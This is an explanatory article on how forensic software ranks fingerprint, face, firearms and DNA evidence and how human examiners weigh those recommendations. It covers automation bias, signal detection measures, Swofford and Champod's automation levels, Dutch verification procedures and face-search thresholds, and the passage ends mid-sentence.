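# Software recommendations and human examiners in criminal investigations

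## What does it mean for software to recommend and an examiner to decide?

Police forces and forensic laboratories use software to search collections too large to go through by hand, such as databases of fingerprints and faces, images of fired cartridge cases, and the contents of seized phones and computers. The software picks out a small number of items, and an examiner, a person trained to compare such evidence, looks at them and records a conclusion. A recommendation here is any output that points the examiner towards an answer, whether a ranked candidate, a score, a label or a flag. Under the usual procedures, the recommendation alone does not determine the conclusion, and the examiner is responsible for it.

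Fingerprint searching took this form to save labour. Machines that sorted punched cards could narrow a search by pattern type, but examiners still had to look through every card that came out, according to a history from OJP, the grants and research arm of the US Justice Department. In the early 1960s, the FBI, the British Home Office and others began working on automation to reduce those cards to a very short list of probable matches. The resulting technology is called an automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS. Despite the name, an ordinary AFIS search for a crime-scene fingerprint only produces a list, and an examiner still has to make any identification.

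### One fingerprint, from window frame to report

Suppose a burglar leaves a fingerprint on a window frame and a crime-scene officer photographs it. Examiners often call this impression a "mark" and use "print" for one that police record from a known person. The steps in this example follow *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). Riemen manages the Dutch national police's system, which the paper presents as a benchmark, so the paper is best read as an insider's account of how the work should be done.

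1. Suitability (examiner). An examiner judges whether the mark holds enough detail to search. If detectives already had a suspect with prints on file, the examiner would compare those first, and an identification would make the search unnecessary. Here there is no suspect.

2. Encoding (software, with corrections by the examiner). The software locates minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and turns their positions into a map. A fully rolled print has between 40 and 100 of them. The mark on the window frame is partial and smudged, and the software finds 14, two of which are really scratches in the paint. An examiner can delete those and add points that the software missed. The Dutch police run the first search on the software's own encoding and have an examiner edit it only if that search fails.

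3. Search (software). The software compares the map with those in the gallery, the database of known prints, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The score expresses how alike two maps are under one manufacturer's formula. It is not the probability that the two impressions came from the same finger, and a score of 2,400 does not make a common source twice as likely as a score of 1,200.

4. Candidate list (software). The highest scorers come back in order. In the layout that Indovina (2009), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to explain such searches, each line has a rank, a subject number and a score. For the window frame, rank 1 scores 2,410, rank 2 scores 1,960, rank 3 scores 1,905, and rank 20 trails at 410. Unless the agency has set a threshold, a minimum score for reporting a candidate, there will be a rank 1 whether or not the burglar's prints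 are in the gallery.

5. Comparison (examiner). The examiner puts the mark beside the leading candidates, typically the first 10 to 20, and checks whether the minutiae agree in type, in position and in the number of ridges between them. The Dutch examiners who carry out the full examination after a hit must finish and lock their analysis of the mark before the print appears on the screen. They then use blue for any feature that they noticed only with the print's help.

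6. Decision (examiner). Our examiner rules out ranks 1 and 2 and finds strong agreement at rank 3. The 2023 draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2023), an American standard, allows five conclusions: source exclusion, inconclusive with dissimilarities, inconclusive, inconclusive with similarities, and source identification. For an identification, the agreement must be such that the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement of features in an impression from another source. The examiner has to express any of the five as an opinion and not as a fact.

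7. Verification (other examiners). North Carolina's state crime laboratory, in its *Technical Procedure for Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), requires a second qualified examiner to repeat the work independently for every identification, exclusion and inconclusive result. Dutch practice adds blind verification: two more examiners each carry out a full examination without knowing the other's result. If they disagree, the case can go to three others, and if those three cannot agree either, the most cautious opinion stands.

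Examiners call the human part of this sequence ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The North Carolina procedure describes the databases as "tools" for the people doing ACE-V, and on paper the software and the examiners have clearly separate roles.

The software has more influence than the word "tool" suggests. Its ranking determines which 20 people, out of perhaps millions, an examiner will look at. Once North Carolina's examiners have identified a mark, they may record that no further comparison is required, so candidates lower on the list can go unexamined. A Dutch case reaches the verification queue only after an earlier examiner has declared a hit, so the verifiers know that somebody saw a match, though not who. Agencies can also change how much they leave to the software, up to "lights-out" searches that run with no examiner.

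### The same arrangement in other fields

In face search, software converts a photograph or video still into a numerical template and ranks a gallery of known faces by similarity. A person, not always a trained examiner, then compares the images. Firearms databases rank images of the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. A firearms examiner then compares the actual bullets or cartridge cases under a comparison microscope and reports an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result.

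DNA mixtures, samples that contain DNA from several people, fit the pattern less well. The analyst chooses the assumptions, such as the number of contributors, and the software calculates how strongly the data support one account of the mixture over another. That number can go into the report, so the analyst mostly decides which inputs to use and whether to accept the output. On seized devices, software checks files against lists of known material and labels or ranks the rest. The examiner opens the files that the software has flagged and may never open the others.

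### Leads and evidence

Before anyone has compared the prints, the person at rank 3 is an investigative lead, which is information that justifies further inquiry but does not establish identity. Some laboratories also give detectives potential identifications from a database search as leads. Evidence for a court has to address a different question. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which is guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes investigative leads from court evidence by the reasoning behind each.

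Investigative opinion starts from a finding and offers possible explanations for it, such as where a mark could have come from. It does not indicate how strongly the finding counts for or against anyone, and the Regulator wants practitioners to make that clear to whoever receives it. Evaluative opinion starts from two propositions that cannot both be true, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. Here they might be that the mark came from this person's finger, and that it came from somebody else's. The expert assesses how much more probable the observations would be under the first than under the second, and gives the answer as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the observations are 1,000 times more probable if the person is the source than if somebody else is. It does not mean that the person is 1,000 times more likely to be the source than not, which depends on all the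 other evidence and is for the court to judge.

Laboratories elsewhere in Europe make a similar distinction. According to slides published by NIST, their network's guideline covers evaluative reports for court but not investigative or intelligence reporting. American fingerprint examiners generally report a category rather than a ratio, but Thompson (2023) points out in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* that the category rests on the same two probabilities. The examiner weighs them mentally, without measuring them, and reports an identification if the ratio seems high enough.

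A similarity score ranks candidates and is neither kind of opinion. It can rank them well without showing how often fingerprints from two different people would produce a score of 1,905.

### Relying on the software too much, or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished two kinds of error.

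A commission error is following wrong advice. In the burglary, the examiner would identify the person at rank 1, blaming every discrepancy on smudging because the score was so high. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. Suppose the burglar's print had ranked 34th and the list stopped at 20. An examiner who found no match on the list and concluded that the burglar had no prints on file would have made an omission error. "No hit" accurately describes the search, but as Gibb and Riemen explain, a search can fail for many reasons when the right person is in the database, such as a badly recorded print.

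Showing that a software recommendation caused an examiner's error requires comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation. Agreement with the software does not prove automation bias, because examiners are meant to follow good advice. A single mistaken identification does not prove it either, because the examiner might have made the same mistake without seeing the software's ranking.

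The opposite failing is under-reliance. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that some users distrust an aid and depend on it less than is optimal. The distinction goes back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley separated the misuse of automation (over-reliance) from its disuse (under-reliance), as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts. An examiner who has seen many worthless rank 1 candidates may only glance at the next one and exclude the true source. Teaching examiners to distrust the software would therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

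Both failings differ from the bias that comes from irrelevant case information. *Latent Fingerprint Examination* (Thompson, Black and colleagues, 2017), a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, uses the term contextual bias for cases where information with no bearing on the scientific judgement affects the conclusion. Standard examples of such information are a suspect's confession and criminal record. Thompson's later paper defines information as relevant to the examiner's task if it changes how probable the observed features would be, assuming either that the prints share a source or that they don't. A curved surface is relevant because it distorts the mark. A confession may make guilt more likely, but it is irrelevant to the examiner's task because it has no effect on the ridges.

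By that test the software's output is partly relevant. Thompson and colleagues quote a NIST expert group that listed the fact that a print came from an AFIS search as both relevant and potentially biasing. It is relevant presumably because a search picks out the most similar prints from an enormous number, and a larger gallery contains more close lookalikes. A candidate found this way is therefore more likely to resemble the print closely even if someone else left it. An examiner who took this into account would ask for more agreement before identifying a top-ranked candidate, while automation bias would incline the examiner to accept less. Hiding the search from examiners would remove information they ought to weigh, whereas hiding a confession would not.

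### Telling ability from caution

Two examiners can make different mistakes because one is better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones, or because one needs less evidence to declare a match. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) apply it to fingerprints in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* and note that face and firearms comparison involve the same kind of judgement.

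Take pairs of impressions whose true origin the experimenter knows. In a mated pair both come from the same person; in a non-mated pair they come from different people. The hit rate, H, is the share of mated pairs that the examiner calls a match. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-mated pairs that the examiner calls a match, each of them a false identification. Two numbers follow:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

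c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.933) is about 1.5. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the examiner tells mated from non-mated pairs, and a d′ of 0 means the examiner is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the examiner needs before saying "match". It is positive for a cautious examiner and negative for one who readily calls a match. Both formulas are based on the assumption that perceived similarity follows a normal curve for each kind of pair, and that the two curves have equal width. The formulas don't give finite values when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers make a small correction in those cases.

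Two hypothetical examiners both have a d′ of 3. One is cautious, with a c of 1, and the other is neutral, with a c of 0. Neither may answer "inconclusive".

| | Cautious examiner | Neutral examiner |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| False alarm rate | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| False exclusions in 1,000 mated pairs | 309 | 67 |
| False identifications in 1,000 non-mated pairs | 6 | 67 |

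On these 2,000 pairs the cautious examiner makes 315 errors and the neutral one 134, and a test that counted right answers would rank the neutral examiner as the better of two equally able people. A candidate list has a different mix. With 20 candidates and at most one true source, something like 100 mated pairs to 1,900 non-mated would be closer, and there the cautious examiner makes 43 errors to the neutral examiner's 134. (Real candidates are harder than this, because the software has selected them for their resemblance to the mark, and d′ would drop for both.)

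The value of an identification changes too. The likelihood ratio for an examiner's report of a match is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is about 111 for the cautious examiner and 14 for the neutral one. Thompson shows that lowering the threshold for identification always shrinks this ratio when the threshold lies where two normal curves overlap. In casework, however, examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, so Thompson's model has one threshold for identification and a lower one for exclusion, with inconclusive results in between.

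A recommendation could raise d′ by drawing attention to real detail, or it could lower c for the candidates near the top of the list without changing d′. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) imagine two analysts searching thousands of digital files. One has a suggested match with a high confidence score, and the other has tools for exploring the data but no suggestion. Both correctly name the same suspect, but they may have required very different amounts of evidence.

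Written procedures do little to keep c, the amount of evidence an examiner requires, constant. Thompson observes that ACE-V prescribes steps but supplies no standard for how much similarity is enough. The AAFS Standards Board published its standard on conclusions in 2025, but it does not cover how an agency defines or validates the criteria for choosing among them. An examiner who requires less evidence when the software ranks a candidate first can therefore complete every required step and will still report the conclusion as an "identification".

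## Who makes the final call?

An examiner's signature on a report shows who takes responsibility for the conclusion, but not whether the examiner reached it alone and then checked it with a program, or saw the program's answer first and agreed with it. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, sorted such arrangements into six levels, modeled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. They use "algorithm" broadly, for anything from a decision rule to a statistical model, and their main example is fingerprint examination.

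### Six levels, from no algorithm to algorithm only

Swofford and Champod place a laboratory on the scale by asking when the software runs, how much the reported result depends on it, and how the laboratory resolves conflicts between the software and the examiner.

| Level | Examiner's role | When the software runs | What settles a conflict | What the conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Evaluates the evidence | Never, for the evaluation | No conflict can arise | Examiner's opinion |
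| 1. Algorithm assistance | Evaluates the evidence | After the opinion, if the examiner wishes | Examiner's discretion | Examiner's opinion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | Evaluates the evidence | After the opinion, always | Written procedure | Examiner's opinion, supported by the software |
| 3. Algorithm-informed evaluation | Evaluates the evidence with the software's output in hand | Before the opinion, always | Written procedure | Software's output, supported by the examiner |
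| 4. Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Checks that the software suits the evidence and has run properly | The examiner forms no opinion | Written procedure | Software's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | None | The examiner forms no opinion | No conflict can arise | Software's output |

Suppose an examiner is comparing the mark from the window frame with an impression from the person at rank 3. The laboratory also has a program that measures how strongly two impressions correspond, and laboratory procedure requires an output of at least 100 for an identification. The examiner thinks the impressions match, but the program returns 40.

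At level 1 the examiner doesn't have to run the program. An examiner who does run it can disregard the result of 40 or ask a colleague for a second opinion, and the program's output stays out of the report. Swofford and Champod recommend this level only as a short pilot, because no formal safeguard stops an examiner from wrongly dismissing the output. At level 2 the examiner must run the program, and the result of 40 blocks the identification until the laboratory has completed its procedure for conflicts.

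At level 3 the examiner would have seen the 40 before interpreting the ridges. At level 4 the examiner checks only that the mark is clear enough for the program and that the program has run correctly, and the laboratory reports the output regardless of the examiner's own view of the ridges. At level 5 nobody looks at the mark.

### Why it matters who goes first

Levels 2 and 3 both require the output to meet the laboratory's criterion and the examiner to agree before an identification is made. They differ only in the order of these two steps, which would not affect the result if the output could not influence the examiner.

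Imagine 10,000 non-mated pairs. Working alone, the examiner would wrongly identify 100 of them, and the program would wrongly pass 500. If the two make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong about the same pair roughly 5 times. Now let the examiner see the output first. An examiner who goes along with one in ten of the program's wrong passes makes 50 false identifications, and one who goes along with all of them makes 500. (The figure of 5 is optimistic even at level 2, since a close non-match that fools the program may well fool a person too.)

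Forming the opinion first also leaves a record of the examiner's initial view. At level 2, a laboratory can count how often examiners disagreed with the program and how often they then changed their minds. At level 3, it has only the final opinion, which the program may already have influenced.

Swofford and Champod call level 3 the key transition between human and algorithm. From that level on, the output is part of the basis for the opinion, so a court is more likely to take an interest in the algorithm itself. Swofford and Champod are not quite consistent about how much the opinion depends on the output. In their summary, the conclusion rests on the algorithm's output, with the examiner in support. In their discussion of admissibility, the output is only one of many factors behind the examiner's opinion. These descriptions give the examiner different jobs, so a laboratory adopting level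 3 would have to choose between them.

Withholding the output also means that an examiner at level 2 cannot take it into account, even when it is better than the examiner's own judgement. At both levels, requiring the examiner to identify a match and the program to pass it loses some true matches. If the examiner would identify 90 of 100 mated pairs and the program would pass 90, only about 81 would meet both conditions, again assuming the two decisions are independent.

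### Where existing tools fit

Swofford and Champod put traditional fingerprint work at level 0, even when it begins with a database search, because an AFIS helps with searching, storage and retrieval but has no substantive role in evaluating the evidence. Cole and Sola write in *First impressions matter* (2025) that no vendor has marketed an AFIS as able to determine the source of a partial crime-scene mark. Their study is based on interviews with 21 people from laboratories, universities, AFIS companies and government.

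Level 0 describes the last step fairly well, but it leaves out the search. The search runs before the examiner has formed an opinion about any candidate, and this timing separates level 3 from level 2. The search also determines whom the examiner considers, and the order of the list matters too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled AFIS results and examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

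Rating selection and evaluation separately is clearer. In an ordinary fingerprint search, selection is close to level 4, because an examiner prepares the mark and checks the encoding but the software picks the candidates. Evaluation is at level 0. When a search ends in "no hit", selection accounts for most of the result. Adding a level 2 statistical check to evaluation would not help identify a burglar whose print the software ranked 34th.

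Firearms database searches have the same two-part structure. The microscope comparison is at level 0 and uses richer evidence than the images the software ranked, but the ranking still influences which items people fetch from storage.

In ten-print identification, police take a full set of prints from a person and software checks whether that person is already on file. This process can run at level 5 because ten deliberately recorded fingers offer far more detail than one smudged fragment. Swofford and Champod considered full automation practical for comparisons of this kind but impractical for partial, degraded marks. Two years later, Gibb and Riemen reported that fingerprint units were beginning to explore lights-out (fully automated) processing of crime-scene marks in daily work.

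DNA mixture software is closest to level 4. Swofford and Champod describe its output as the sole basis of the information, since people struggle to interpret such mixtures unaided. Sallavaci similarly writes in *Algorithms on Trial* that forensic software lets experts give opinions that were previously impossible. An analyst who cannot interpret the mixture alone has no independent opinion to record first, so the level 2 safeguard cannot be used.

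But "procedural oversight", the human role at level 4, understates what DNA analysts do, because the result depends partly on the assumptions they choose. *Extending the Discussion on Inconsistency in Forensic Decisions and Results* (2024) revisits a trial in which several laboratories used such software and examines why their likelihood ratios differed. The choice of program also matters. Cole and Sola note that the two leading commercial products, TrueAllele and STRmix, have sometimes given very different results for the same evidence. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2025), commenting on a dispute over how courts should use these programs, found the two sides directly opposed and blamed a lack of clarity about the expert witness's role.

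### How the Dutch police divide the decision

The Dutch national police have people evaluate fingerprints but divide the work among as many as eight of them. According to Gibb and Riemen, only the examiner who assesses a mark's quality at the start knows the circumstances of the case. That examiner also sets the level of search, from 1 to 3, according to how much the mark could prove. In their example, an attacker assaults someone inside an apartment and leaves through the front door. A bloody mark on the hallway wall would get more effort than a mark on the inside of the door. Examiners do not work on cases from their own region.

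One examiner launches the search and a different one assesses the result. The second examiner takes the mark from a queue, looks at the candidates and records a hit or no hit. After a no hit, this examiner corrects the encoding and searches again. If there is still no hit, a third examiner can repeat the process, depending on the level of search. When the permitted rounds run out, the system automatically issues a report of no recognition.

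After a hit, two more examiners carry out the blind examinations of the mark described earlier. While one is working on the case, the system greys it out in the other's queue. In many laboratories, the first examiner hands the result to a colleague, often a more senior one, and may comment, for example, that the identification is easy. Dutch examiners receive the case through their queues instead, so they have no opportunity to pass on such comments with it.

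If the two blind examiners disagree, the fingerprint staff first ask the police forensic unit whether it needs the disagreement resolved. Often it does not, because other marks have already been identified as coming from the same person. The file then records that nobody pursued the disagreement, and a court can ask for the full procedure later.

Otherwise three new examiners examine the mark by hand and then meet. One of them chairs the meeting, but the role is temporary and carries no seniority. They first agree on which minutiae are reliable and then compare the print using only those. If they still differ, the most conservative opinion prevails, which in practice means "inconclusive".

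No individual has the last word under this arrangement, and neither does the software. The software's score has no vote, although the examiner reviewing the list can see it. (The police are considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates.)

The procedure checks for false identifications more thoroughly than for missed matches. Two people examine every hit blind, while the main protection against a missed match is another search. Gibb and Riemen report that examiners miss true sources far more often than they make false identifications. They cite an American study that found rates of 7.5% for misses and 0.1% for false identifications, and say that the Dutch police see similar rates. They do not report how often the two examiners disagree or how often the panel of three ends in "inconclusive", so their account explains how the procedure works but not how much it improves accuracy.

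### Settling a disagreement

Examiners disagree often enough for the rules on who makes the final call to matter. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022) reviews several studies of disagreement. In one, 23 participants judged whether fingerprint marks were good enough to support an identification, and they were unanimous on 48% of 520 mated pairs. Unanimity is hard to reach among 23 people, but even if only one person dissented on each of the other pairs, two participants chosen at random would have disagreed on about 4.5% of all the pairs. In a study of palm prints, examiners made an identification 45 times where the consensus was exclusion.

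A conservative rule like the Dutch one raises the amount of evidence a group requires. Suppose three examiners decide independently, and each would identify 80% of difficult mated pairs and 5% of difficult non-mated pairs. If all three have to agree, the group identifies 51% of the mated pairs and about 0.01% of the non-mated ones. If two out of three are enough, it identifies 90% and 0.7%. Examiners on real panels talk to each other, so the gap would probably be smaller, but the rule can affect the outcome more than the choice of examiners.

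Slides published by NIST describe another way to decide. A panel examines the evidence blind and then meets. It need not be unanimous and may make more than one recommendation. The laboratory's technical leader hears the arguments for each opinion, examines the material step by step and decides what to report. This avoids defaulting to "inconclusive", but the result depends heavily on one person, who has already heard everyone else's views.

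These procedures cover disagreements between people, but at levels 2 and 3 an examiner's conclusion can also conflict with the software's output. Swofford and Champod recommend handling such conflicts with a protocol that Montani and colleagues published in 2019 as *Resolving differing expert opinions*. They consider it a reasonable framework, provided that the laboratory writes it into its operating procedures. The laboratory would in effect treat the software's output as a second opinion that someone has to reconcile with the examiner's.

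Reconciling the software's output with the examiner's conclusion would mostly mean finding out why they differ, since a program cannot discuss or reconsider its result. In the window-frame case, the output of 40 might come from the two scratches that the software wrongly marked as minutiae. Staff could delete them and run the program again. Or the mark might be more distorted than any in the tests that validated the program, in which case the output deserves little weight. If neither explanation holds, the laboratory needs a rule for whether to follow the examiner or the software. Swofford and Champod want laboratories to make such protocols public, including what staff may enter into the program and how they should interpret the result.

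American guidance on resolving conflicts covers disagreements between examiners, not disagreements between an examiner and software. ANSI/ASB 142, the AAFS Standards Board's document on fingerprint examination, has this scope. One commenter on a draft wanted its provisions to be mandatory, but the board's committee kept them as recommendations. When another commenter asked for a bibliography, AAFS replied that the document was "consensus-based, not research-based". *Best Practice Recommendations for the Resolution of Conflicts in Toolmark Value Determinations and Source Conclusions* (2023) also covers conflicts between examiners, specifically those that arise during verification. It is a proposal for firearms and toolmarks from OSAC, the US body that develops forensic standards under NIST.

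Agreement among examiners is also an imperfect measure of the truth. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a proficiency test on which the true answer was elimination, but the test provider accepted "inconclusive" as correct too because it was the most common response.

### Replacing the examiner or supplementing one

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features. Swofford and Champod quote its suggestion that such analyses should become fully objective, so that an automated system or "human examiners exercising little or no judgment" could do the work, an arrangement that amounts to level 4 or 5.

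PCAST did not want laboratories to stop using examiners in the meantime. In an addendum to its report, it defined a subjective method as one involving significant human judgement, and said that the method's validity can be established only by testing how often examiners get the right answer. Even so, the Justice Department was reportedly balking at the recommendations before the report came out, according to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016).

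The case for giving software more authority starts from human inconsistency. Swofford and Champod point out that fingerprint examiners often take no measurements, and that two examiners, or the same examiner on two occasions, can reach different answers on a borderline mark. Examiners may also be poor judges of their own reliability. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (2022) cites a survey of 183 forensic examiners from several fields, some of whom thought false positives were impossible in their discipline. When asked, 79% could not name a source for their estimates of error rates.

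Swofford and Champod also cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical prediction. On average, the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate. The review is weaker support than it seems because it covered forecasts and diagnoses in fields such as medicine, education and parole, and those results don't show whether software can tell a smudge from a ridge ending in a fingerprint.

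Practitioners have a specific reason to keep the examiner in charge. Swofford and Champod concede that the fingerprint algorithms available to them did not account for every type of feature an examiner can use. An examiner may notice a scar, or a change in pressure halfway across the mark, that the program cannot represent. The objections Cole and Sola heard were more about working life. Interviewees described examiners who feared having to explain in court a calculation they did not understand, and laboratories that did not want to be the first to lose a case over it.

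Researchers also objected to PCAST's approach. In *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, Evett, Berger and colleagues rejected treating the scientist as a black box, judged only by how often the answers are right, and defended the use of calibrated expert knowledge. An average error rate cannot show how strong the evidence is in a particular case.

Champod (2017), in *Reliable experts in pattern evidence*, slides for the US National Commission on Forensic Science, sketched a system that black-box testing might lead to, in which experts take about 200 trials per period and enter casework only after a run with no false alarms. An examiner with a true false alarm rate of 1.5% could still pass by chance, with a probability of about 5% if all 200 trials were non-mated pairs (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

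Swofford and Champod favour using software to supplement the examiner. For crime-scene fingerprints, they recommend a pilot at level 1, then level 2 or 3, and higher levels as the technology improves. Swofford has a stake in this because he wrote FRStat, a free program that measures the strength of a fingerprint match. Staff at the US military's main forensic laboratory used it in casework and testified about it. Critics later published a sustained technical critique of the program, and one of Cole and Sola's interviewees worried that it might stop working after a Windows update.

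Both camps assume that somebody in the laboratory should decide whether the print came from this person. Alex Biedermann and colleagues dispute that. As the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarises their argument, an identification is a decision that requires more than the forensic observations. It also depends on how probable a common source was beforehand and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the usual notation of decision theory, it is justified only if

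likelihood ratio × prior odds > cost of a false identification ÷ cost of a missed one.

Suppose the burglar is one of a million people in the gallery, all equally likely at the outset, and the comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 10 million. The odds that the candidate is the source are then about 10 to 1. Those odds justify an identification if a false identification is five times as bad as a missed one, but not if it is a hundred times as bad. How much worse a false identification is is a value judgement that can't be derived from the ridges or the software. Full automation would still involve that judgement, made in advance by whoever set the threshold.

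The latest international standard, ISO 21043-4:2025, leaves this decision with practitioners. It allows them to give a categorical opinion whenever they judge that their observation would be impossible under any alternative. That judgement sets the denominator of the likelihood ratio to zero, which makes the ratio infinite, so no evidence about alibis or access can count against the identification. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) criticise the standard for taking a decision away from the court. A judgement of impossibility is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that examiners sometimes make false identifications.

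### What laboratories were doing in 2025 and 2026

For fingerprints, most written procedures still amount to level 0 with a human check. North Carolina's 2025 procedure is typical in leaving the evaluation to people. Some countries limit examiners' discretion with a numerical minimum. Poland requires at least 10 to 12 matching minutiae for an identification, and the Dutch police also apply a minimum. This restricts examiners without involving software, but they still decide whether two features match.

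Software has not moved further up the scale partly for commercial reasons. Most of Cole and Sola's interviewees, who were generally sympathetic to statistical methods, thought a statistical model belonged inside AFIS, where examiners already work. Vendors saw no demand for one, and laboratories could not ask to adopt a product that nobody had built and validated. Interviewees suggested several solutions, including adoption by the FBI, a requirement for accreditation, or a federal rule making fingerprint testimony inadmissible without such a tool.

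After the interviews, one AFIS vendor began presenting research on building a statistical model into its software, but it had not yet added a button for examiners to run the model. If it does, laboratories will have to decide whether examiners can use it before recording an opinion or only afterward.

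## What does the examiner see?

For now, the software mostly shows a fingerprint examiner a list of prints with a number beside each. Face examiners see much the same thing. The number is not the chance of a match, and a high number from one program can be weaker evidence than a low number from another.

### From two pictures to a number

A face-search program finds the face in each photograph and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. Engineers train the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Finally, the program compares two templates and produces a single score. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes these steps.

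One common method is cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

If templates held only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Real templates hold hundreds of numbers, and the arrows for two strangers are usually close to right angles, so a score far below 0.96 can be strong evidence. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched a gallery of about 13,000 people with a program of this kind. On good photographs, using a threshold of 0.495 gave the right answer in 99.8% of searches, both for people in the gallery and for people outside it. If the maker multiplied these scores by 100, a very strong match might show as 60 out of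 100.

Other makers use different scales. Grother reports the scores from four programs for the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart.

| Program | Score | Non-mated pairs that score this high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
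| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48 in 100 | Failed match |

The older NEC program's score of 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.4118 but is much weaker evidence. To interpret a score, an examiner needs the false match rate at that score, shown in the third column, and a candidate list doesn't normally include that rate.

A score may not be one continuous measure. Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly (2016), in *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, describe a Motorola fingerprint system that compares prints in up to three stages. A pair that fails a quick check gets −1 and goes no further. A pair that fails a second, somewhat better check gets between 0 and 300. Only the remaining pairs get the full comparison and a score above 300. Scores of 290 and 310 therefore come from different calculations, so they are not simply 20 points apart on one scale.

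Suppose a screen shows a score of 98 out of 100 beside a face. The chance of a match also depends on facts that aren't in the two photographs, such as whether the culprit is in the gallery and how many other people there look similar, so it may not be 98%. Most programs would give this pair of photographs the same score whether the gallery held 1,000 people or 10 million, although the candidate is much less likely to be the culprit in the larger gallery.

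### A fixed list or a threshold

Searches generally have two settings, the number of top candidates to return and the threshold, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test that the UK Home Office commissioned. Grother illustrates the difference with eight gallery images that score from 3.142 down to 0.016. With no threshold and a list length of eight, a person reviews all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the person reviews only the top one, and if that image had scored 2.9, the list would have been empty.

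Like the fingerprint search in the burglary, a face search that returns a fixed number of candidates always has a rank 1, as *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes. If the culprit is not enrolled in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the ranking alone does not show this. Pangelinan and colleagues know of no standard, in research or in practice, for deciding whether the person is in the gallery.

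An empty list indicates that the person is not in the gallery, provided that the threshold suits the photograph. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the program ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, it also returned nobody when the person was absent. But the photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for images of other quality.

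Pangelinan and colleagues tested the program without that adjustment. They blurred or shrank good photographs and kept the threshold at 0.495. In the worst case, only about 5 pixels separated the eyes. The program then reported fewer than 2% of the people in the gallery. An investigator would have received an empty list almost every time and might have concluded that the culprit had no photograph on file. The best threshold for the worst images was about 0.3, but nobody can set it in advance without knowing what kind of image will arrive.

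They propose searching for the same face with ten versions of one program instead, each trained from a different random starting point. The system treats the person as enrolled only if all ten versions rank the same candidate first. On the worst images, the ten results agreed for only 28% to 46% of enrolled people, depending on the gallery, but when they agreed, the candidate was the right person at least 97% of the time. A threshold retuned for each condition accepted more of the enrolled people, but 16% to 34% of the identities it accepted were wrong, and no police force could retune it this way in practice. The blur was artificial, and all the photographs were of Black men. The largest gallery held about 13,000 people, and a gallery of many millions would create more chances for all ten versions to rank the same lookalike first.

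Police forces also have a reason to prefer a low threshold, because it produces more names. British forces search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. When police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce bias, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained that the more accurate setup produced fewer potential suspects. The chiefs reversed the change after a month. At the roughly 25,000 searches a month in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the lower match rate would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a candidate each month. It is unknown how many of those candidates would have been the right person, and therefore how many useful leads would have been lost.

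### How many of the candidates are wrong?

Suppose the program returns everyone who scores at least 98 out of 100, and one non-mated pair in a million scores that high. The gallery holds 10 million people. On average, each search will return

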